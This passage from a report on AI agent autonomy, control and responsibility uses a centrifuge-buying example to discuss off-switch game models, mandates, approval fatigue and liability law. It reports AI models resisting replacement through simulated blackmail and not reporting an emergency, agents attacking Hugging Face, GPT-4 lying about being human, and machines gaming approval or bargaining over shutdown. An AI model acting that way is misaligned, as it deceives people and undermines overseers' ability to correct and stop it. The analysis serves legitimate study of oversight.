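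Some lies pass this test. Hooker and Kim give the example of the office workers in Amsterdam who told the Nazi police that they did not know where Anne Frank's family was hiding. Their aim was to avoid giving the family away, and they would have achieved it even if everyone with that aim had lied and the police had believed none of them. A machine cannot pass by making its reason artificially narrow, such as lying only to suppliers in one town on Tuesdays, because the test applies to its real reason for lying, which is to get a discount.

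A second principle forbids interfering with another agent's plan. Plans have conditions. If someone plans to cross the road provided no car is coming, a robot that pulls her out of a car's path does not interfere with her plan. Likewise, if the institute plans to buy a centrifuge provided it fits through the door, the machine may block an order for one that is too wide. But it must not spend the money on a freezer for a clinic, because that would defeat the institute's plan.

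On this account, a truly autonomous purchasing machine would normally keep to its mandate. But Hooker and Kim also hold that interference that prevents only unethical behaviour does not violate anyone's autonomy. If the machine judged that the institute had an unethical purpose for the centrifuge, it could block the purchase. Because it would judge for itself when the institute deserved its cooperation, even an ethical machine would not be under the institute's authority as the principal–agent model requires.

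Hooker and Kim's argument changes what counts as autonomous without making any dangerous machine safer. Under their definition, a machine that lies to suppliers is not truly autonomous, but the suppliers still lose money. Bostrom points out that a system can fall short of demanding standards of reason and still be very powerful, so he could accept their conclusion without changing his predictions. The premise that coherence requires ethics is also open to dispute. A machine confident of being the stronger party might accept a rule that the strong take what they can, and this is not obviously incoherent.

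Hooker and Kim agree that machines which are merely independent of human control are a threat, and recommend that nobody build independence without true autonomy. They call building true autonomy extremely daunting, and say engineers may manage it only in limited areas such as driving or household chores. A truly autonomous machine would have to produce reasons for its actions, whereas a neural network's output is only a cause of behaviour. The machine would also have to work out what would happen if everyone acted on those reasons.

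Wright and Sparks take a position in between. They want machines to reason about which ends are good, but do not ask for Kantian autonomy, which they think machines may never have. They object to Russell's design because people sometimes want things that are not worth wanting, and a machine that only tries to find out what people want will help them get those things. If the purchasing machine worked as Wright and Sparks propose, its designers would have deliberately made it able to disagree with the institute. That could prevent some bad purchases, but when the two disagreed, the institute would have no independent way to tell whether the machine had better judgment or a fault in its training.

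### Evidence from current systems

In June 2025 the AI company Anthropic published an experiment on what it calls agentic misalignment, which *I must delete the evidence* (2026) summarises. The researchers gave a model access to the emails of a fictitious company. The model could learn from them that the company was going to replace it with an AI agent that had different goals, or that the company was changing its strategy. In many cases the model acted against the company to defend its original goal, sometimes through simulated blackmail. In one scenario, an executive was trapped in a room that was getting colder and running out of oxygen, and the model often chose not to report the emergency. The researchers described that scenario as "highly improbable".

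These models were defending a goal that people had given them, so their behaviour looks more like Bostrom's goal preservation than the adoption of a new end. When the company changed its strategy, the model in effect kept pursuing a goal that its principal had withdrawn. Their interests then diverged, even though the goal was once the company's own. Resistance to replacement is harder to interpret, because the model might be protecting either its goal or itself. Giving the replacement the same goal can separate the two motives, since a model protecting only its goal would have no reason to resist.

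Malenfant's game about hidden hazards offers better evidence of a goal that did not come from the task. Fable 5 usually uncovered the hazard even when that lowered its score, which cannot be explained by pursuing the assigned task too hard. But the goal may not be the model's own, since its developer may well have trained it to protect people. The result fits a benign interest that a developer built in at least as well as it fits a goal that nobody intended.

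Zhou and Ackerman found that models have stable preferences, but this is weaker evidence of divergence because the preferences did not affect how well the models worked. A preference that appears only when someone asks about it cannot make a machine's purchase differ much from what the person wants.

Thorstad is reassured by how well language models understand what people mean. He gave GPT-4o, which he describes as far from the best model, the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But this was one conversation about an imaginary case, and a model that rejects an action when asked about it may still take that action while working on a task.

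Machines' interests appear to have diverged from people's in July 2026, when a large group of AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concludes that the agents seem to have mainly wanted to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. METR also found that agents joined in despite recognising that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. It warns that its records were incomplete and that it had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the analysis.

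This kind of motive looks more like overzealous pursuit of a good score than a goal unrelated to the task. But it does not explain why some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information that would help the others. They might have learned to cooperate this way in training, or worked out that the group's success would eventually help them too.

The agents' behaviour alone may not show why they misbehaved. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside researchers to find out whether particular training runs reinforced such misbehaviour or whether it emerged unexpectedly, and to check whether the developer's planned remedies address the cause. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

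## Control: who can stop, correct or redirect the machine

When an institute's machine is about to order the wrong centrifuge, somebody has to stop the order, whatever caused the mistake, because an investigation that takes months would come too late.

Having the right to stop a machine is different from being able to. Suppose the mandate allows the laboratory manager to cancel any order before it ships, but the machine places its orders at three in the morning and the supplier ships them at six, so the manager cannot use her right. A technician at the data centre that hosts the machine, by contrast, can cut its power at any time but has no right to interfere with the institute's purchases.

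Control means the effective ability to stop, correct or redirect the machine. Stopping it takes the least knowledge. The manager has to notice that a centrifuge has the wrong voltage before she can correct the order, and she has to know what the machine is looking for before she can redirect the search.

The mandate determines who has the right to stop, correct or redirect the machine. Control is the ability to do so, which depends on practical matters such as speed and access, and also on the machine's behaviour if it can bypass its off-switch.

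### The off-switch game

As the conflict game illustrated, a machine with a goal has a reason to resist being switched off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, looked for conditions under which a machine that could disable its off-switch would leave it alone. Their game has two players, a human and a robot whose only aim is to do what is best for the human. The human knows whether the robot's plan would be good for her, but the robot is unsure. It moves first and has three options:

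- It can act at once, without giving the human a chance to stop it.
- It can switch itself off.
- It can defer, which means announcing the plan and waiting while the human decides whether to switch it off.

Suppose the purchasing machine has found a refurbished centrifuge that has a 60% chance of suiting the laboratory. Buying it is worth 10 to the institute if it suits the laboratory and −20 if it does not. The manager can tell whether it does.

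| | Suits the laboratory | Does not suit it | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 10 | −20 | −2 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a manager who never errs | 10 | 0 | 6 |

Deferring is best because the manager allows good purchases and blocks bad ones. The machine loses nothing by being stopped, since she stops it only when the purchase would have hurt the institute. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the human never errs, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks its plan could turn out well or badly. They compare this to the theorem that free information cannot make a decision worse on average.

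The result depends on a link between the human's choice and the robot's goal. If she pressed the switch at random, the robot would never do better by deferring to her than by choosing the better of acting and switching itself off.

### When the human makes mistakes

Now suppose the manager makes the wrong choice with probability $e$, whether the purchase is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

$$0.6 \times 10(1-e) - 0.4 \times 20e = 6 - 14e,$$

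which is better than switching off as long as $e$ is below about 0.43. The limit falls if the machine is more confident. When it is 90% sure that the centrifuge is suitable, acting is worth 7 and deferring is worth $9 - 11e$, so it should defer only if $e$ is below about 0.18.

| Machine's confidence | Acting | Deferring, no human error | Highest error rate at which to defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% |
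| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A machine that is certain will act on its own unless the human is perfect. This is sometimes the right policy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should not offer an off-switch to the unaccompanied toddler it is taking to preschool.

Overconfidence does harm here too, as it did when the machine had to choose between two sizes of centrifuge. Suppose the manager errs a quarter of the time, and the machine puts the chance that a purchase is good at 90% when it is really 60%. By the machine's estimate, acting is worth 7 and deferring 6.25, so it acts. At the true 60%, acting is worth −2 and deferring 2.5. Tomašev and colleagues point out that current AI models are prone to overconfidence even when they have their facts wrong.

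Designers cannot solve this by making the machine as uncertain as possible about what the institute wants, because it could not then choose a sensible centrifuge to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that a robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has, and that the loss from excess uncertainty grows with the number of options. That loss could be large for a machine that searches a whole market.

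A single error rate is also a crude description of a human. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extend the analysis to any beliefs the robot might hold and any pattern of human error, including different error rates for good and bad plans. If the manager blocks a good purchase with probability $f$ and approves a bad one with probability $g$, deferring at 60% confidence is worth

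$$6 - 6f - 8g.$$

A manager who approves everything has $f = 0$ and $g = 1$, so deferring to her is worth −2, the same as letting the machine act alone. She has no control over the purchases even though she has the right to stop every one.

In these versions the machine's beliefs about the human are given. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), the human instead first sends the machine a set of her choices, from which it learns what she likes. In the running example, she compares risottos made with different amounts of butter. The machine then decides whether to adopt a new recipe, keep the old one or defer to her.

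Benavoli and colleagues prove that a machine will defer to a human who sometimes errs only if it is uncertain about her preferences, though uncertainty may not be enough. In 1,000 simulated cases, a machine that kept only its single best estimate of her preferences never deferred, whereas machines that also tracked their uncertainty sometimes did. The researchers conclude that developers should avoid learning methods that give no measure of uncertainty.

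A machine has less reason to defer when communicating lowers the payoff, as in the earlier example, where asking the staff took time worth 3. Benavoli and colleagues show that a machine with no uncertainty will never defer, even to a perfectly rational human, if sending messages lowers the payoff.

They also consider a human who cannot rank her options, perhaps because one centrifuge is quieter and the other is faster. Neither deferring nor acting may then be clearly better for the machine. They expect it to defer more often here, because several preferences are harder to learn than one, but they do not prove this.

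All these versions equate acting without asking with disabling the switch. This is too pessimistic about ordinary machines, since one that orders a centrifuge without permission may still stop at once when the manager cancels the job. The original game is also too optimistic in one respect, because the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that with another source, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needed, and then decide for itself. If it could find out for certain whether the centrifuge was suitable, it would get 6 without the manager's help, more than it gets by deferring to someone who makes mistakes.

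### A machine with an end of its own

So far the machine's payoff has been the same as the institute's. Now suppose the machine gains 8 if the purchase goes ahead, whether or not it is good for the institute, perhaps because the seller will give the machine computing time for its own project. The manager still makes no mistakes and blocks the 40% of purchases that would be bad for the institute.

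Acting is now worth 8 to the machine and switching off is worth 0. Deferring is worth 0.6 × 8 = 4.8, so the machine acts. The manager's veto carries no information relevant to the machine's objective, so to the machine it is equivalent to a random shutdown.

To get the machine to defer, the institute has to compensate it for being stopped. If the machine receives $x$ whenever the manager stops it, deferring is worth $4.8 + 0.4x$ to it, which reaches 8 when $x$ is 8. The expected compensation is then 3.2, so the institute keeps 2.8 of the 6 it gains from having a veto, which is still better than the −2 it would get if the machine acted alone.

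This marks the border between the two models. If the machine pursues only the institute's interests and is suitably uncertain about what they are, the institute can stop it without offering anything in return. If the machine has a goal of its own and can get around the switch, the institute has to offer it something in exchange for its cooperation. The manager may still have the right under the mandate to cancel the purchase at will, but in practice she has to negotiate with the machine.

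Which model applies also depends on whether the machine can bypass the switch. If it cannot, the manager can stop it however much it would gain by acting, so the principal–agent model still applies. A machine with goals of its own also does not always resist. If it also values each unit of the institute's payoff at $w$, acting is worth $8 - 2w$ to it and deferring is worth $4.8 + 6w$, so it defers without payment once $w$ exceeds 0.4.

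Compensation also changes the manager's decision. It is worth paying 8 to stop a purchase that would lose the institute 20, but not one that would lose it 5, so she will allow purchases that lose less than 8. The payment may also rise above 8, because the institute would pay up to 20 to prevent a loss of 20. If the two sides split the gain equally, the payment would be 14. The machine therefore has a reason to exaggerate what it stands to lose. In Benavoli and colleagues' game, by contrast, the human has no reason to mislead the machine, because both want the same thing.

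Paying the machine to shut down looks more like paying a ransom than a price if the machine is spending the institute's money. The equal-autonomy model gives the institute no authority over the machine, but it also gives the machine no authority over the institute's account. Payment makes more sense when the machine is giving up something it was entitled to, such as computing time it has earned.

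A designer could avoid paying anyone by writing the compensation into the machine's objective, so that being stopped scores 8. Wängberg and colleagues describe a family of such proposals, called "indifference" because the machine has no reason to favour one outcome over the other. The amount has to be exact. If being stopped scored 10, deferring would be worth 8.8 and the machine would gain by proposing purchases that the manager was sure to reject. An indifferent machine also has no reason to protect or repair the switch. Only someone with authority over the machine's objective can use this method, so it is a principal–agent remedy, although it looks like the payment that equals might agree on.

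### Mandates and agreements

The two models offer different instruments for keeping control:

| | Principal–agent model | Equal-autonomy model |
|---|---|---|
| Setting limits | A mandate that the principal writes | An agreement that both sides accept |
| Checking the work | Approval points | Verification, often by a third party |
| Ending the arrangement | Revocation at will | Cancellation on agreed terms |
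| Dealing with a breach | Narrower permissions or retraining | Penalties and lost deposits |

Tomašev and colleagues' framework for delegation contains both sets. On authority, a machine can hold standing permissions for routine tasks that are easy to undo. For high-stakes tasks, it should get access only when needed and only for the duration of the task, with human approval where appropriate. A machine that delegates part of its job should pass on only the permissions needed for that part. If the machine's reputation suddenly drops, or a monitoring system detects suspicious behaviour, an automatic "circuit breaker" should cancel its permissions and those of every machine it has delegated to.

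Revocation prevents further actions but does not recover money that the machine has already sent to a supplier. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want stricter controls on irreversible steps. In the centrifuge purchase, the obvious place to require approval is just before the order becomes binding.

Under the same framework, contracts must protect the party doing the work as strictly as the party delegating it. They should include compensation for cancellation and a right to renegotiate if circumstances change. The compensation resembles the payment of 8 in the off-switch game. When a company runs the machine, the compensation can cover that company's costs. It becomes a payment to the machine only if the machine has something of its own to lose.

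Tomašev and colleagues suggest enforcing such contracts by holding the payment in escrow (with a neutral third party) until someone verifies the result, and by requiring a deposit from the worker. In the earlier example of the fake delivery record, the machine made 19 by faking and 10 by working carefully. If a check catches one fake in five and withholds the bonus, faking still earns 15 on average. If the machine also lost a deposit of more than 25 when caught, careful work would be the better choice.

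Deposits work only against a party that owns something and responds to losing it. Revocation requires neither, but it requires control over the machine. A contract can work without that control if a court or some other institution will enforce the penalty, which is probably the main reason to consider agreements with machines that people may be unable to stop.

### Levels of autonomy

An approval point gives the manager some control, but designs differ in how often they give her a say. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, distinguish five levels by the role that the user plays. Applied to the centrifuge, they look like this:

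| Level and user's role | What the machine does | How the manager can intervene |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Suggests searches and summarises quotes on request | She runs the purchase herself |
| 2. Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | She can edit its work or take over |
| 3. Consultant | Runs the purchase and asks for her preferences | She can pause it and request changes |
| 4. Approver | Asks only when it is stuck or needs a signature | She can approve or reject |
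| 5. Observer | Completes the purchase alone | She can read the log and use an emergency off-switch |

All five levels describe operational autonomy, because the user sets the task in each. Feng and colleagues stress that the level is a design choice separate from capability.

At level 5 the manager can stop the machine but cannot correct or redirect it. The off-switch helps only if she notices a problem in time. In the refurbished-centrifuge example, if she stops a bad purchase with probability $d$ and never interrupts a good one, the arrangement is worth $8d - 2$. The institute would be better off with no machine if she caught fewer than one bad purchase in four.

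Feng and colleagues propose that independent bodies issue "autonomy certificates", which would state the highest level of autonomy at which a machine operates with given tools in a given setting. A new tool could invalidate the certificate. To find the level, an evaluator would first test the machine without a user's help, then gradually add help until it succeeded often enough. A machine that needs a user because it lacks skill could receive the same certificate as one whose designers made it wait for permission. Only the requirement to wait is a safeguard, since an unskilled machine may soon improve.

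They also warn against treating level 4 as much safer than level 5. If a machine can do something dangerous after one click of approval, the risk may be much the same as if it needed no approval.

### Whose instructions come first

The manager may also have less authority than she thinks, because developers rank the parties who give their models instructions. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, tells Claude to trust three parties in roughly this order: Anthropic, operators (businesses that build products on the model), and users. If a vendor built the purchasing machine on Claude, the vendor would be the operator and the manager a user. Her mandate would apply only within limits set by Anthropic and the vendor.

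OpenAI's Model Spec, as revised in September 2025, sets out a more formal chain of command. Root rules come first, and neither developers nor users can override them. System, developer and user instructions come next, followed by guidelines that serve as defaults. For long tasks, the document calls for an agreed scope of autonomy with a "shutdown timer", a point at which the model must stop unless the user confirms that it should continue.

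Both documents let the model refuse some instructions. Claude may openly object and refuse to take part even when Anthropic asks for something seriously unethical, but it may not lie, sabotage the work, or resist shutdown or retraining. The Model Spec tells the model to refuse requests that a higher-ranking rule forbids, but gives it less room for its own moral judgement than Claude has. It also bars the model from adopting goals such as preserving itself or avoiding shutdown.

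In terms of the off-switch game, the machine may switch itself off when a human tells it to act, but it must not act when a human with the proper authority tells it to stop. Refusing to act is compatible with the principal–agent model because the institute could still withdraw the mandate, even if it lost a purchase that the machine declined to make.

Under the constitution, Claude should give very high priority to human oversight even when it is confident in its own judgement. This requires more deference than the off-switch game, where a machine that is certain has no reason to defer to anyone who might be wrong. Claude's position resembles the earlier case of a machine that accepted changes to its goal because it highly valued not obstructing the institute.

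These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, not how the models actually behave. In Anthropic's experiment on agentic misalignment, models often worked against a company that was about to replace them.

### The case against full autonomy

Some researchers think developers should rule out the highest level of autonomy. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) defines a fully autonomous agent as a system that can write and run its own code beyond predefined constraints. The paper sets out its own five levels, based on how much the model decides. At the lowest, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. Over the next three levels, the model comes to choose between paths, then how to use a tool, and then which steps to take and when to stop. People still decide what functions exist at these levels.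 At the top level, the model creates new functions and the system is in control.

They argue that people face more risks as they give up more control. They reviewed research, product descriptions, industry surveys and news reports, and assessed how greater autonomy affects 14 values, including accuracy, privacy, safety and efficiency. Some benefits grow with autonomy, since a more independent assistant can do more for its user, but many risks grow too. An error in choosing a tool can spread through later steps, and a machine that writes its own code may create security holes that its developers did not foresee. They found no clear benefit that requires full autonomy.

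In 1980, American computers wrongly reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews ran to their stations before people compared different warning systems and discovered the mistake.

The main objection to a ban is that it would rule out artificial general intelligence, a machine with human-level abilities across the board, if Totschnig is right that such a machine has to be fully autonomous. Supporters hope such a machine would help end hunger, limit climate change and make everyone richer. Mitchell and colleagues reply that humans should keep some control over any such machine that is built. This doesn't answer Totschnig, who thinks a general intelligence could come to revise whatever goals people gave it. But it does show that the promised benefits are not in themselves a reason to give up control, since nobody has shown that curing diseases or growing more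 food requires a machine that people cannot stop.

Feng and colleagues raise a more practical difficulty. If the information is too complicated for the user to understand, her interventions may make the result worse. The same can happen in the off-switch game, where consulting the manager lowers the expected value from 7 to 6.25 when the machine is correctly 90% sure and she errs a quarter of the time. This is an argument against asking her about every purchase, but she could still keep a switch for emergencies.

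The paper's definition of full autonomy is perhaps the weakest part of its case. Writing and running code depends on capability as well as authority, and a machine that does so inside a sealed test environment may be easy to stop. Full autonomy becomes worrying when the machine can act "beyond predefined constraints", but the paper does not say how to tell when a constraint is strong enough.

### Where people want authority to stay

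Most users seem to want something between operating a machine and observing it. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI. They wrote 45 scenarios, five for each of nine areas of life, from travel and household management to personal finance and mental health. Each person judged one randomly chosen scenario from each area, for a total of about 2,600 judgements, or roughly 58 per scenario.

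People were more willing to hand over communication and travel to an AI agent than mental health, physical health and professional work. They wanted more automation if they trusted the agent more, had already used AI for the task or expected to save money, and less if they thought they would lose personal fulfilment. Concern about privacy varied widely between areas, but once the researchers took the other factors into account, it did not predict how much automation people wanted.

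In their written answers, people often favoured what Wheeler and colleagues call bounded autonomy, in which the machine could do much of the work but a person would stay involved, supervise it or make the final decision. The survey therefore separates doing a task from having authority over it, much as the principal–agent model does.

The survey also found that people who wanted the AI to lead wanted more automation, but these are nearly the same preference. Respondents judged written scenarios, and people who say they want the final decision may behave differently after approving a hundred purchases. Wheeler and colleagues cite an earlier study by Yijia Shao and others, covering 844 tasks in 104 occupations, in which workers most often preferred an "equal partnership" with AI agents. This refers to sharing the work, which does not mean that workers would accept a machine free to reject their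 goals.

### Whether oversight survives use

People may find it hard to keep the final authority they want. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". A user has to pursue her own goal while judging whether each step the machine proposes is correct and safe. The machine produces plans, searches and explanations faster than she can read them, and keeps asking for permission. After a while she stops paying close attention to what she approves, a problem known as approval fatigue. She is also more likely to agree with the machine's recommendation if she sees it before forming her own view.

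Delegation may weaken human control over time. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are for the rare cases in which they must step in. A manager who no longer buys equipment herself may eventually be unable to recognise a bad purchase.

The formula for separate error rates shows how much this could matter. Suppose the manager never blocks a good purchase and at first approves only 10% of the bad ones. Deferring to her is then worth 5.2. If fatigue raises her approval rate for bad purchases to 70%, deferring is worth 0.4, and above 75% the institute would be better off without the machine, even though her formal authority has not changed.

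Fatigue also gives a rational machine less reason to ask. At 90% confidence, acting is worth 7 and deferring is worth $9 - 9f - 2g$, where $f$ is the share of good purchases the manager blocks and $g$ is the share of bad ones she approves. If she approves no bad purchases, the machine should defer to her as long as she blocks fewer than 22% of the good ones. If she approves 70% of the bad ones, that limit drops to about 7%.

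Mitchell and colleagues are also concerned about how approval affects training. Developers often use approval as a sign that a model has done well. If tired people approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training may produce models that are better at getting approval but no better at the task, even if nobody intends it.

Their paper combines research on aviation, medicine and software with users' accounts of their own experience, but it does not measure how quickly people who supervise AI agents get worse at it. Some of its evidence was presented as preliminary, such as a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who used language models to write essays. But the effects of fatigue and lost practice are well established for older kinds of automation, and it would be surprising if they did not also occur with AI agents.

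Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. The second objection is that better explanations will solve the problem. They reply that explanations can be wrong, that few people read them closely, and that explanations do nothing about long shifts. The third is that well-aligned machines will not need supervision. They reply that nobody has yet built such machines, and that training machines on the approvals of tired supervisors would not help.

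The proposed remedies are for both developers and employers. The manager could write down what she would buy before seeing the machine's choice. The machine could present related decisions in a single batch instead of interrupting her for each one. Employers could enforce breaks, rotate staff, have them make some purchases unaided, and bar anyone who benefits from a purchase from approving it. Some of these measures have drawbacks. Early evidence suggests that users dislike systems that make them think harder, and tracking how long people spend on each approval is a form of workplace surveillance.

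The institute can test whether the manager still catches the machine's errors. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in a machine's output and counting how many the supervisor finds. If the manager approved eight out of ten unsuitable centrifuges, she would need rest, practice or fewer decisions to make, and giving her more authority would not help.

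## Responsibility: who answers for what the machine does

Suppose the tired manager approves one more order, for a refurbished centrifuge. Three months later its rotor breaks at full speed, and a fragment injures a visiting student. The machine chose the centrifuge, the manager approved the order, a vendor built the machine on another company's model, and the institute deployed it. The student wants to know who will pay her hospital bill, and probably whose fault it was.

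Causing a harm, deserving blame for it and being liable to pay for it are different things. The technician who switched on the centrifuge helped to cause the injury, but nobody would blame him if he had no reason to suspect the rotor. An employer may have to pay for an employee's careless driving even if the employer did nothing wrong. A manager who approves orders without reading them deserves some criticism even if every centrifuge works and there is no harm to pay for.

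### The responsibility gap

Philosophers usually hold that a person is to blame for an outcome only if she had enough control over what happened and knew, or was in a position to know, what might result. Both conditions go back to Aristotle. Porter's (2021) doctoral thesis, *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, adds that she must have contributed to causing the harm and must be the kind of agent that can bear responsibility.

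Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines which learn can leave these conditions unmet. Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, quotes his description of situations in which "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them. The argument for a responsibility gap, a harm for which no one meets the usual conditions of being responsible, runs roughly as follows:

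1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if she had control over what caused it and could have foreseen it.
2. A machine that learns from data follows rules that nobody wrote, so its developers cannot foresee everything it will do.
3. Its users cannot foresee this either, and often cannot step in quickly enough.
4. The machine is not a moral agent, so it does not deserve blame.
5. Some harms therefore have nobody to blame.

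Robert Sparrow reached a similar conclusion about autonomous weapons in 2007. If a weapon that picks its own targets does something that would otherwise be a war crime, he argued, it is unfair to blame the programmer or the officer who sent it, and no one can meaningfully punish the weapon. He took this as a reason not to use such weapons.

Porter thinks the premise about control is true in some cases. In one of her examples, a care home uses a robot to help residents stand up. A resident expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside, and the combination makes the robot pull too hard, hurting his shoulders and wrists. The people who chose to use the robot have control in the sense that it is running because of their decision. But control also requires that the machine's behaviour respond to a person's reasons, and no carer would treat the noise of a lawnmower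 as a reason to pull harder.

The gap covers only harms that people failed to foresee without being negligent, so it is narrower than the argument may suggest. If the manager approved the centrifuge order without reading it, or the vendor skipped its tests, the student can blame them in the ordinary way. An employer is arguably negligent too if it knows how approval fatigue weakens oversight and still gives one manager two hundred orders a day.

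### Tracing responsibility to the people who delegated

A drunk driver may have no real control over his car when it crashes, but we blame him because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving. Porter applies a similar idea to machines, arguing that when people delegate to a machine, the consequences are as attributable to them as if they had acted personally, even if they had neither control nor knowledge when the harm occurred.

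This follows from three features of delegation: a person starts the task, the machine carries it out in her place, and she authorises it to do so. Starting something does not by itself make a person responsible for what happens. Someone who organises a cricket match, for example, isn't responsible when the ball knocks out a fielder. But a machine that takes a person's place with her authority acts in her name.

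Porter counts several people as principals: the user who hands over the task, those who approve the machine for that purpose, and the developers who constrain its behaviour. In the centrifuge case, this would include the manager and the vendor's engineers, but not a scientist whose discovery the engineers used. Porter's definition is broader than the one in this report, which excludes the engineers because they do not set the institute's ends.

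Attributing a harm to someone means that she is open to moral appraisal for it, not necessarily that she is to blame. On Porter's account, she deserves blame if she was negligent or if the purpose of delegating did not justify the risk to other people. Whether she deserves blame therefore depends on what harm she risked, how she exposed people to it and why. Faster vaccine research might justify a small risk of a bad purchase, but saving a buyer one afternoon probably does not justify ordering a high-speed rotor that nobody has inspected.

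The drunk driver is an imperfect comparison because he could foresee a crash, while Porter's principals, by assumption, could not foresee the particular harm. They could still foresee that something might go wrong, which seems enough to make them answerable for taking the risk. But if they took every reasonable care and had a good purpose, then on her account nobody is to blame, much as when a healthy tree falls on a passer-by. Her argument identifies who owes the student an explanation, but it does not guarantee that any of them was at fault.

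### Activation and shared roles

Calderonio's argument suggests that Porter has the relation wrong, because starting a program is activation, not delegation. He imagines a car factory that runs by itself once a person presses a start button. Unlike an animal, which can ignore a stimulus, a machine cannot object to the input that starts it. The machine then executes a program, and on this view there is no second agent to delegate to.

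Calderonio applies this to a test of GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. The model was trying to get past an online check designed to keep out bots, with the help of a hired human worker. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to be a person with impaired vision. The testers had suggested using the worker and had prompted the model to reason about its answer, but they had not told it to lie. Calderonio reasons that if the lie was the machine's own act, the machine is an agent and should answer for it, but he thinks the lie was not its own act.

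This does little to weaken Porter's argument, because people can start a task, put a machine in a person's place and authorise it without the machine's consent. The principal–agent model as defined here doesn't require that consent either. Calderonio is also unsure how responsible the person who pressed the button is. If a part is missing and the factory redesigns the car instead of stopping, he thinks it may be too much to hold that person responsible for the whole outcome. His argument rules out blaming the factory's robots, but it doesn't establish who should be blamed instead.

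*Delegating Responsibilities to Intelligent Autonomous Systems* (Dodig-Crnkovic, Basti and Holstein, 2024) treats moral responsibility as a role within a system of people and machines, not a trait of individuals. Its example of a machine that could fill such a role is a design that learns ethical guidelines and uses formal logic to assess its decisions.

That is a sensible way to prevent accidents, since somebody or something has to check the rotor. But having a job is different from answering for it when it goes badly. A smoke alarm has the job of warning people, but when it fails, people ask who made it and who last changed the battery. Giving the purchasing machine 30% of the responsibility for the student's injury would in practice let everyone else off 30% of theirs if the machine could not apologise, pay or lose anything.

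### How the law makes principals pay

Courts can make someone pay without settling all of this. Kolt gives two aims for liability: to compensate people who are harmed and to give those who build and use machines a reason to be careful. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, set out the main routes in American law. Together with the rules of agency law that Kolt describes, they come to this:

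| Route | Who pays | What the injured person has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised act | The principal | The agent committed a legal wrong within its authority, or the principal approved the wrong afterwards |
| Vicarious liability | The employer | An employee committed a legal wrong in the course of the job |
| Negligent selection or supervision | The principal | The principal was careless in choosing or overseeing the agent |
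| Product liability | The manufacturer or another firm in the supply chain | A defect in the product caused the harm |

An employer is generally not vicariously liable for an independent contractor, so a court would look at how much control the principal had. How much supervision is reasonable also depends on the task. Gabison and Xian would expect more supervision of a machine that designs a public library and orders the materials than of one that books a holiday.

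The first two routes require a legal wrong by the agent. A machine has no legal duties, so strictly speaking it cannot commit a legal wrong. A court could instead ask whether a human buyer would have been careless to order the same centrifuge. Kolt cites Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who favour objective standards of this kind and argue that replacing a human agent with a machine should not reduce the care a person owes to others.

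Deciding how well the machine must perform is harder. Under agency law, agents with special skills must meet a higher standard, so a machine built to buy laboratory equipment might have to perform better than a general assistant doing the same job. Kolt warns that large developers could respond by avoiding specialised machines and leaving them to firms with less money to spend on safety.

The knowledge condition reappears in the law of negligence, which covers only harms that someone could have foreseen. Kolt doubts that this limit suits machines whose behaviour is so hard to predict. If nobody could have foreseen the purchase of a cracked rotor, the student's negligence claim fails for much the same reason that she has nobody to blame. Strict product liability avoids this problem because she has to prove a defect but not carelessness. However, software has features of both a product and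 a service, and American courts usually judge services by negligence.

### Where agency law strains

Gabison and Xian point out that because software cannot consent to being an agent, the company that provides it may face risks it never considered. One answer is to hold that company strictly liable, because it can often prevent an accident more cheaply than its customers can. Users may be unable to find a defect in the machine or fix one they find. But the company cannot anticipate every use, and a machine tested on buying office furniture may later be used to buy centrifuges. Gabison and Xian therefore want legislators and courts to make clear who is liable, so that companies and customers can divide the risk by contract. That may work for the vendor and the institute, but the student is not a party to their contract.

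The duty of loyalty forbids an agent to take undisclosed profits from the principal's business, help the other side in a deal, compete with the principal or misuse confidential information. The purchasing machine cannot benefit from a bribe, but the company behind it may have designed it to serve the company's own interests. The position paper *Agents Aren't Agents* therefore treats the company that deploys a machine as the legal agent. In one of its examples, a fictitious literary agency uses machines to pitch novels to publishers, and the author's legal agent is the firm.

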